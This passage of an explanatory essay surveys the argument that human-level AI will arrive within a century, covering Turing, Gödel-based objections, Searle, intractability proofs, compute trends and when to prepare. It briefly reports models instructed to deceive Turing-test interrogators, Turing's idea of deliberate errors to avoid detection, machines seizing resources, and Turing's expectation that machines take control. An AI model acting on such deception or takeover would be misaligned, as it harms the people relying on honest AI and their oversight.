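# The argument that human-level AI will arrive within a century, and what it implies about when to prepare

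## The argument in four steps, and the decision it is meant to inform

Human-level AI means an artificial system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. An old argument in philosophy and computer science concludes that such a system will probably exist within a century. People who accept that conclusion disagree about what it asks of them. Some hold that preparation (research on making such systems safe, new laws, institutions that could manage the change) should start at once; others hold that it is too early to do such work well. The argument itself is short:

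1. Human brains are physical objects with human-level intelligence, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
2. Such a machine could help design better machines.
3. Computing and AI research improve at a compounding rate.
4. Therefore human-level AI, and then something beyond it, will probably arrive within a century.

The claim about brains is an existence proof, the claim about machines designing machines is a conditional, the claim about growth is an extrapolation, and the conclusion is a probability. Evidence therefore bears on each differently, and a good objection to one may not affect the others. The philosopher David Chalmers later wrote the argument out as formal premises, but the plain version is enough to begin with.

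### What "human-level" refers to

Many writers now use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, writes in its short guide *AGI* that the term commonly means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but that definitions vary.

Definitions of human-level AI differ on price, among other things. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count. It should for someone who fears that a machine might seize resources illicitly, since a single expensive system could do that. For someone who wants to know whether machines will replace workers, the system has to cost about as much as a person. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 used a strict definition,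 high-level machine intelligence, which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Wording of this kind moves dates by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires that employers put the machines to use, was 2116. (RAND, the American policy institute that published their work, discloses that language models wrote most of the prose and that researchers checked it.)

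Because AI skills are uneven, a machine at least as good as people at everything would be far better than people at many things, as AI Impacts points out. The first human-level AI may therefore look very superhuman, and some of its expected effects may come before it exists. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more fundamentally that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and tools, and that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. This seems right as a criticism of using the phrase in a mathematical theorem, but a forecast can use a rougher threshold. The drawback, as Sarma and colleagues note, is that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to the goal or very far from it, depending on what remains in the other 20 percent.

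### The steps, and what could count against them

This part of the argument is an existence proof, so it needs only one example. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives a short, careful statement of it. No single brain can do everything that people do, so a brain can't serve as proof that one system could. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example, and counts the cost of a task as the labour of the one person who does it.

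The page then gives reasons to think machines could perform above the human level. Many tasks, such as the board game Go, leave room to improve on human performance, though people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly and choose lunch about as well as possible. Brains also evolved under limits on energy and skull size that don't apply to machines. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second. Firing rates and chip cycles measure different things, so the comparison suggests that there is room for improvement but not how much, and AI Impacts concedes that it has seen no careful accounting.

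All of this concerns physical possibility, which means that the laws of nature permit something, even if nobody has the resources or knowledge to make it. Feasibility also requires that people can achieve it with the time, computing power and knowledge they will have. AI Impacts illustrates the difference with a waterfall. The water at Niagara Falls was in some exact arrangement ten minutes ago, so that arrangement is physically possible, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. Nobody can record where all the water was, and even a fairly detailed copy would soon diverge from the original. AI Impacts doesn't think either problem applies to intelligence. It adds that existing AI systems already do many human-like tasks at some level, and it considers all this strong, though not conclusive, evidence that superhuman AI is feasible.

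A proof that human thought includes something no computer can do would count against this step. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) offers one, but the proof depends on the assumption that human reasoning is sound in a certain weak sense. Even if the proof holds, it shows only that some physical processes are beyond ordinary computers, and a different kind of machine might still make use of them.

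In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that brains are wholly physical, but they reject the inference that a universal computer can simulate a brain because it can simulate any finite physical system. They point out that the premise is a conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, they argue, simulating a brain would require already having the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings.

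One weakness of the comparison is that an engineer does not have to reproduce any particular brain, since any system that can do the tasks would do. Landgrebe and Smith reply that learning from examples fails as well. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, meaning roughly that past data do not determine the odds of future events, so a system that did well on past data is not guaranteed to do well on new data. But people face the same problem, and human-level AI only has to cope with a changing world as well as they do. Observation can inform this dispute about feasibility. If machines keep failing in new situations that people can handle, that would support Landgrebe and Smith.

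The claim that a human-level machine could help design better ones can be true even if nobody ever builds the machine. Its support is close to a matter of definition, because AI research is itself intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is the name for a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to produce rapid growth to superintelligence, an artificial system far beyond the ablest people in nearly every intellectual field. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the word in much this sense.)

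There are several objections to the step from AI that could help with AI research to an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that expects a decade or more to pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that is superintelligent, because ideas get harder to find or because hardware and data limit progress. If the first human-level system costs far more than a researcher, it will also add little to the research effort until the cost falls. Kevin Kelly (2017), a writer on technology, objects that intelligence is not a single quantity, like loudness, that could be turned up past the human level. That is a fair warning against ranking mice, people and machines on a single scale, but recursive self-improvement requires only that AI get better at the tasks involved in AI research.

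The conclusion depends less on this conditional than the usual version of the argument suggests, because human research alone could produce human-level AI within a century. Self-improvement matters mainly to the claim that AI will then go beyond the human level, and to when human-level AI arrives, if machines below that level already speed up the research.

The argument next turns to measuring compounding growth, where a modest difference in the annual rate produces an enormous difference in the result. A quantity that multiplies by *g* every year reaches *g*ⁿ times its starting value after *n* years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train leading AI models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Ten years of fourfold growth multiplies the total by about one million, and ten years of sixfold growth multiplies it by about 60 million.

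The extrapolation would be weaker if growth in computing power slowed, or if it continued without bringing the abilities people expected. Sarma and colleagues rate the computing trend as one of the more robust signals available, but note that computing power is necessary for capability, not sufficient. They also cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good human-written public text between 2026 and 2032.

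*If and Then*, by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), gives an example of how an extrapolation can go wrong at the start. In 2002 immobilised patients with brain implants could spell at 2 bits a minute, and four years later the rate was 40. The draft minutes of a workshop included a projection from this that communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that steering a device by concentration was a step towards transmitting thoughts. If it wasn't, there was no trend to extend, even if the arithmetic was correct. Whether more computing leads towards human-level AI is the same sort of question, and a growth curve alone is not enough to settle it.

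The remaining parts of the claim are "probably" and "within a century". AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI seems likely at some point, but gives no date. Its conclusion also depends on a premise that the four-step version leaves out, that somebody will want to build such AI. The economic value would be at least on the scale of the world's labour market, and AI Impacts expects the builders to capture a substantial part of it. However, legal or social penalties could cancel the incentive, and AI Impacts calls this premise "relatively uncertain".

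The probabilities of these steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives 95 percent to human-level AI being physically possible, 80 percent to it being feasible within a century if it is possible, and 80 percent to somebody building it in time if it is feasible. The product is about 61 percent, so the conclusion is still probable, but much less so than any single step.

No single observation can refute a probability, but decades of stalled progress should lower it and decades of fast progress should raise it. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean an estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A timeline is most useful when it gives a probability for each year, because a forecast with a median of 2060 could put the chance of arrival by 2035 at one in ten or at almost zero. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI has yet resolved, so nobody can tell from the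 track record whose forecasts to trust.

### From possible to urgent

Suppose a town on a wide estuary is considering a bridge. The laws of nature allow a bridge that long, so it is physically possible. It may still be infeasible, if the mud is too deep for any foundation that engineers will know how to lay at an affordable price. Even if it is feasible, it may not open by 2045, because the council may prefer to spend the money on a hospital. And even if everyone agrees that it will open by 2045, that alone gives the owner of a café by the ferry landing no reason to act this year, since she can move in six months.

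The ferry company, by contrast, is about to order a boat that takes thirty years to pay for itself, and even a one-in-five chance of a bridge by 2045 might be enough to make it lease an old boat instead. So a likely arrival is neither necessary nor sufficient to give someone a reason to act now.

Nordmann complains that writing on future technology skips these gaps, with sentences that begin with "if" and a remote possibility and end with "then" and a demand for immediate attention. He cites a passage in which Bostrom says that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, and that it is therefore important to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as an inference from "not certain" to "equally probable". That reading is too harsh, since the passage concludes only that the possibility should be considered. His stronger point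 is that ethical concern is scarce. Considering one possibility takes attention from other concerns, and we can't tell how much attention human-level AI should get from the mere fact that it is possible. He observes that people first satisfied themselves that the global warming trend was real or highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead against objections of this type, but only for futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and the societies that will use it. It leaves open whether those futures include truly transformative systems.

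### What a decision about preparation needs

To decide when to prepare, someone who accepts all four steps still needs to know how likely human-level AI is to arrive early, how long preparation takes, how much warning there will be, how valuable early work is, and what would be lost by doing that work if the forecast is wrong.

How early preparation must start depends on its lead time, which is the time from its start until it is of use. If a programme of safety research has a lead time of 15 years and is worthless until it is finished, putting it off for ten years does harm only if human-level AI arrives between 15 and 25 years from now. Before that window, even a programme started immediately would be unfinished, and after it, the delayed programme would be ready too. The decision therefore depends on the probability of arrival within that window, which "probably within a century" does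 not supply. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years when Sarma and colleagues wrote, and if those leaders are right, AGI may arrive before much of the institutional preparation that the RAND report recommends is ready.

Waiting is safe if warning comes at least one full lead time ahead. Researchers disagree about whether it will. Some expect weaker systems to change the world visibly before human-level AI exists, while others think AI could speed up AI research inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Whether waiting is safe also depends on what one is preparing for. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it has large effects on society. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. A ministry that plans retraining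 for workers can watch the labour market and respond, but people who guard against dangerous uses of AI may not have that time, because a capability can do harm before it is widely deployed.

The value of early work is harder to judge. Work done long in advance may rest on a wrong picture of the machines, or it may be the foundation that later work needs. If the forecast is wrong, early work will have used money and attention that could have gone elsewhere, and may also have produced rules for machines that never came. Between 2014 and 2016, writers who shared a forecast drew opposite conclusions from it for reasons like these.

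Values also matter. A government official and a venture capitalist who expect the same timeline may weigh security against innovation differently. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 planning exercises in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

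## 1936–1994: whether a machine could match human intelligence in principle

The human brain is proof that matter can be intelligent, but a computer might be the wrong kind of machine for intelligence. The main reason to think it is the right kind goes back to a 1936 paper on mathematical logic, twelve years before an electronic computer first ran a program stored in its own memory.

### One machine for every procedure

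The German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given statement in formal logic has a proof. Showing that no such procedure exists requires an exact definition of "mechanical procedure". Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by describing an imaginary machine.

The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed, finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table lists what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, and the head starts at the right-hand end. Two rules are enough to add one. On a 1, write 0 and move left; on a 0 or a blank, write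 1 and stop. The machine turns the last two 1s into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1, and stops with 1100 on the tape, which is twelve.

Turing thought such machines were powerful enough because of how a clerk calculates with pencil and paper. A clerk can tell only so many symbols apart, take in only so much of the page at a glance, and be in only so many states of mind that matter to the calculation. Each step therefore corresponds to one or more lines in some table. The claim that these machines can carry out every explicit procedure is now called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. Nobody can prove it, because "explicit procedure" is an informal idea. But the other precise definitions that logicians have proposed all cover the same calculations, though they look very different.

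The table for a machine is a finite list, so one can write it as a string of symbols. Turing then gave the table for a single universal machine. To make it imitate any other machine M, one writes M's table on its tape, followed by whatever M would have had on its own tape. The universal machine then repeatedly checks M's state and the symbol M is scanning, finds the matching line in M's table, makes the specified change on its copy of M's tape, and records M's new state. It does everything M would do, only more slowly, and its own table never changes. This is why one computer can do payroll and play chess, where earlier engineers would have built two devices.

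In the same paper, Turing showed that some questions about what these machines will eventually do cannot be answered by any mechanical method, and it followed that Hilbert's procedure does not exist. Critics of machine intelligence later emphasized this limit.

### From procedures to physics

Universality is a result about procedures. A brain is living tissue that obeys the laws of physics, and it is not obvious that it follows a procedure. To apply universality to the brain, the argument also needs the claim that a computer can simulate physical processes.

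The physicist David Deutsch put that claim in its strongest form in 1985: a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. If a brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate it. Deutsch's principle resembles the Church–Turing thesis but concerns which processes nature contains. Logic does not rule out a universe with a crystal whose vibrations spell out, one after another, the answers to the questions that Turing showed no machine can settle. If physicists found such a crystal, Deutsch's principle would be false, but every theorem in Turing's paper would still be true. The principle is therefore a conjecture about physics, supported by the fact that physicists have not found any process that demonstrably cannot be computed. Landgrebe and Smith object that physics offers good models mostly for artificial or highly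 idealised settings, and a working brain is neither.

Deutsch also showed that an ordinary Turing machine does not satisfy his principle for quantum systems, and he introduced the universal quantum computer as the machine that could. An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum system as closely as one likes, but with known methods the computation required may grow exponentially with the number of particles. If thought depended on large-scale quantum effects, which few neuroscientists believe, simulating it on ordinary hardware would still be possible but might be hopelessly slow.

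The argument for human-level AI requires much less than perfect simulation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, conceded that the nervous system is continuous, so a small error in measuring one nerve impulse may greatly change what happens next. He compared it to a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for π, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. Similarly, a simulated brain that soon diverged from the original would be enough if it still behaved as sensibly.

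Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, but a human life also follows only one path.

### The imitation game and its forecast

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and in the 1950 paper he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later researchers treat as standard, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, each of which tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human.

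Typing hides the players' appearance and voice but still allows questions on almost any subject. Turing's sample questions concern a sonnet, a chess position and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness in his example takes about 30 seconds to add the numbers and gives an answer that is off by 100. The error may be a joke or a slip, but it fits his later remark in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away.

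Turing treated success in the imitation game as sufficient for the kind of intelligence he had in mind, but not as necessary. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose because it is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that if some machine could nevertheless play well, the objection would not matter.

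Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

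The numbers had some reasoning behind them. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing inclined to the lower end, and thought that most of it held visual impressions and that very little served the higher kinds of thinking. Machines with 10⁷ digits were already practicable. He thought that speed was probably adequate too, since the parts of a modern machine worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the programming. He himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working for fifty years could write the whole thing, if they threw nothing away. (Sixty thousand digits a day for fifty years comes to about 1.1 billion.)

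Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does but with a person choosing the changes. Turing had already tried this on a small scale, using rewards and punishments, and did not consider it much of a success.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and most of the paper consists of replies to nine objections. He argued that people who list things no machine will ever do, such as enjoying strawberries and cream or learning from experience, are generalising from the limited machines they have seen. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him,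 because knowing the rules does not mean having worked out their consequences. He called the objection from extrasensory perception "quite a strong one", since he thought the evidence for it was overwhelming, and suggested putting the competitors in a telepathy-proof room. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered it as meant more for propaganda than for deep philosophy.

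### How the forecast fared

No program met the standard in 2000. When researchers later ran the game with early large language models, which learn to write from very large collections of text, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

The first convincing success at the Turing test came in two experiments reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a third. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from the research platform Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with two witnesses side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then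 chose which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The short instructions told the model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human, and gave some background on the game and recent news. The longer "persona" instructions also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included an older model, GPT-4o, with the short instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works from simple hand-written rules. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human, which would be 50 percent of the time if they were guessing.

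| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short instructions | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short instructions | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 17% | 25% | – |

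The 15-minute test used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators who guessed at random would also produce a 50 percent score for the machine, but these interrogators reliably spotted ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing.

Turing's own threshold was 30 percent rather than 50, because an interrogator who is right 70 percent of the time chooses the machine the other 30 percent. On the combined five-minute results, both newer models passed that threshold even with the short instructions, at 36 and 38 percent. ELIZA came within three points of it with the Prolific group. So the forecast came true about 25 years late, and a very simple program could nearly meet its standard when the judges were inattentive. Turing's storage estimate was also far too low for the method that worked. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take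 up more than 6,000 times the storage he estimated, although a smaller program might have done as well.

A smaller test in Finnish gave a similar result. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland completed 36 games, with 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference, but they make it unlikely that the judges found it easy.

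Passing Turing's test showed less than Turing had supposed. Interrogators in the San Diego experiments made small talk in 61 percent of games but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a witness seems, and that in 1950 intelligence was the most obvious thing machines lacked. Bergen added, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear humanlike but seem less able to work out for themselves what that would take. A machine that passes for human for 15 minutes has shown only one of the many abilities that human-level AI requires. The result does remove one old reason for doubt, the belief that no machine could carry on an open conversation.

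### Gödel's theorem

Philosophers and mathematicians meanwhile developed objections that no experiment of this kind could answer. The most technical one starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer program that prints mathematical statements as true corresponds to such a system. The proof applies to a system, F, that includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never yields both a statement and its negation.

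1. Statements and proofs in F are strings of symbols, so one can give each a number. "This string is a proof of that statement" then becomes a relation between numbers, which F can express and check.
2. With this numbering Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
3. Suppose F did contain a proof of G. F could check that proof, and so could also prove that a proof of G exists. But that amounts to the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent.
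4. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G. And since that is exactly the condition under which G is true, G is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine is equivalent to a mind. Suppose someone claims that a certain machine is a complete model of my mind. The machine corresponds to some system F. I can follow the four steps and see that F's sentence G is true, but the machine can never produce G. I can therefore do something the machine can't, so it is not a complete model of my mind. Adding G to the machine as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas held that the same argument works against any machine.

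The weak point is the word "if" in the fourth step. A person can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared. To outdo the machine, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. He has good grounds to think ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but here F stands for everything that a particular mathematician would ever accept, written out as an enormous program, and nobody could tell by inspecting it that it contains no contradiction. Good mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they contained a contradiction.

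Turing had answered an early version of Lucas's argument in 1950. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but said nobody had shown that human minds are free of similar ones. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine does, and that a person who outdoes one machine outdoes only that machine, while another might be cleverer. C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, which puts him in the same position as the machine.

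Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he hoped to find it in a future theory that joins quantum mechanics and gravity. If he is right, Deutsch's principle is false. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he tried to avoid the problem of consistency with roughly this argument. Suppose I am F, so that F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I trust my reasoning to yield only truths, so F yields only truths. So does F′, which is F with the extra statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ must then be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived that sentence from my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F, which is exactly what F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

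David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the faulty premise is that we know our own reasoning is sound. He showed that this premise leads to a contradiction even without assuming that minds are computers. If so, Penrose's contradiction shows only that nobody can have that kind of certainty about their own reasoning. This seems to me to be where the argument fails, and it's also why the 2018 proof in *Non-computability of human intelligence* had to assume a weak form of soundness.

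The objection from Gödel's theorem would be the most damaging of the classic objections if it succeeded, because it denies that a computer could match what people do, at least in mathematics. Its effect would still be limited. A person produces a finite number of statements in a lifetime, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it, so the record of those statements could never contain something no program could produce. A machine could also match people at nearly all intellectual tasks without being able to prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose would disagree, because he thinks ordinary understanding uses the same non-computable ability, but the theorem alone doesn't support that wider claim.

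### Rules, skill and relevance

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts, and Dreyfus argued that human skill does not and could not work this way. A rule applies only in suitable circumstances, so whoever follows it must recognise them. If that takes another rule, the second rule also applies only in suitable circumstances, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing give them a feel for what matters in a situation before they think about it. A driver deciding whether to brake, for example, doesn't first work out whether the weather, the other cars and the price of petrol are relevant. If this know-how does not consist of facts, a program cannot gain it by being given more facts.

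This objection denies that a machine could behave intelligently, so it could block the argument. The best reply is again in Turing's paper. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. People may have no rules of conduct for most of what they do and still be subject to laws of behaviour. Failing to find these laws doesn't show that there aren't any. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from its previous ones.

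A computer can therefore follow rules that are not themselves about braking or relevance. In an artificial neural network, the rules are for multiplying and adding numbers and adjusting the strengths of connections after an error. Whatever sense of relevance the network has comes from training on examples. In 1988 Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treated such networks as a serious alternative to the programs Hubert had criticised, though they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had a body and concerns much like theirs. Hubert's argument has held up well as a criticism of one method, but it does not show that every method must fail.

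Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that little follows from this. The theorem guarantees that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them, and it assumes there is a fixed function to approximate.

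### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, raised a different kind of objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules, which identify symbols only by their shape, to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that the answers read like a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program with the same rules has nothing the person lacks, since it too handles symbols only by their shape. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

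Many of Searle's critics answered that the person is only one part of the system, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rulebook and stored symbols. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese. Critics can respond that this assumes its conclusion, because someone who carried out billions of memorised steps might be running a second mind without having access to what it understands, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

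The argument about human-level AI does not require machines to understand anything. In his Chinese room argument, Searle granted that the room gives perfect answers and concluded that it still lacks understanding. But a room that answered every question as well as the best chemist or lawyer would have the same effect on chemistry and law whether or not anything in it understood. Searle also accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine and allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers might think too, but he rejected the idea that running the right program is enough for thought.

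Turing had met a similar argument in a 1949 speech by the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing imagined questioning the machine about its choice of words, and the machine replying that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If the answers stayed that good, he thought, most people would give up the objection, because the alternative was to doubt that anyone except oneself can think. He overestimated how readily philosophers would give it up. But whether a machine is conscious has little bearing on when it will be able to do people's work, though it matters for how people ought to treat it.

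### Possible in principle, but intractable

A more recent objection accepts almost all of the argument so far. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) agree that scientists can usefully describe human cognition as computation, and deny only that anyone can obtain the right program by learning it from data. Their objection is therefore about feasibility, and they present it as a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

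Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If each additional binary digit doubles the work, a problem of 300 digits takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more digits in the same time.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has access to as many examples of human behaviour as she can use. Each example pairs a situation *s* with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves acceptably in new situations a little more often than chance:

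Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*)

Here A(*s*) is what her program does in situation *s*. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B*ₛ* is the set of those that would pass as human in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 would pass, choosing at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program has to beat 1 percent by the small margin ε(*n*). That margin may shrink as the situations get longer, though not too fast. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries. This is an extremely low bar, and if nobody can reach it in a reasonable time, real human-level AI by the same method looks hopeless.

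Van Rooij and colleagues base their proof that nobody can on a puzzle known to be intractable under standard assumptions. Someone supplies examples, each a string of binary digits with a yes-or-no label, and promises that either a short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing at random. The task is to tell which is true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast general method of learning. She could run it on the examples and test the program it returned. If the program did noticeably better than guessing, the first alternative would be true, and if the method kept failing, the second would be. Her method would solve the intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

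After a talk by van Rooij, Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language research, summarised the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is this hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The problem with the proof lies in that qualification.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones designed to defeat a learner. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on these other examples, so the proof does not show that human behaviour is too hard to learn. It shows only that no method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

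He illustrates the mistake by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet a neural network did it well in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

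Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, and someone speaking mostly produces grammatical sentences, so a learner can ignore most of the patterns that are possible in the abstract. Learning systems also have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, the network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that the examples remain hard to learn from despite their structure, and rule out every inductive bias that would make learning easier.

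Skeptics might look for some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow complicated procedures, and some procedures scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody could recover the rule from the results. Guerzhoy answers that people usually follow such procedures with pen and paper, and that a learner who sees the intermediate steps has an easier job. If the steps are secret, learning the rule may be impossible, but this is uninteresting because, like guessing a well-chosen cipher, it would be as impossible for people as for machines.

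This reply convinces me that the theorem fails as a proof about human-level AI. The reply doesn't show that learning from human data will work, and Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite claim. Human behaviour may still be too hard to learn with any bias that engineers will ever find. But even a repaired theorem would cover only learning from human data. It would leave open whether people could copy the structure of a brain or imitate the evolution that produced it.

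## 1951–2005: self-improving machines, faster computers and the first predicted dates

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the Manchester discussion programme The '51 Society on BBC radio, Turing considered what would happen after people built a thinking machine. He returned to his child machine and gave its teacher two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He then asked his listeners to suppose, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so Turing expected them to outstrip people's "feeble powers" before long. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

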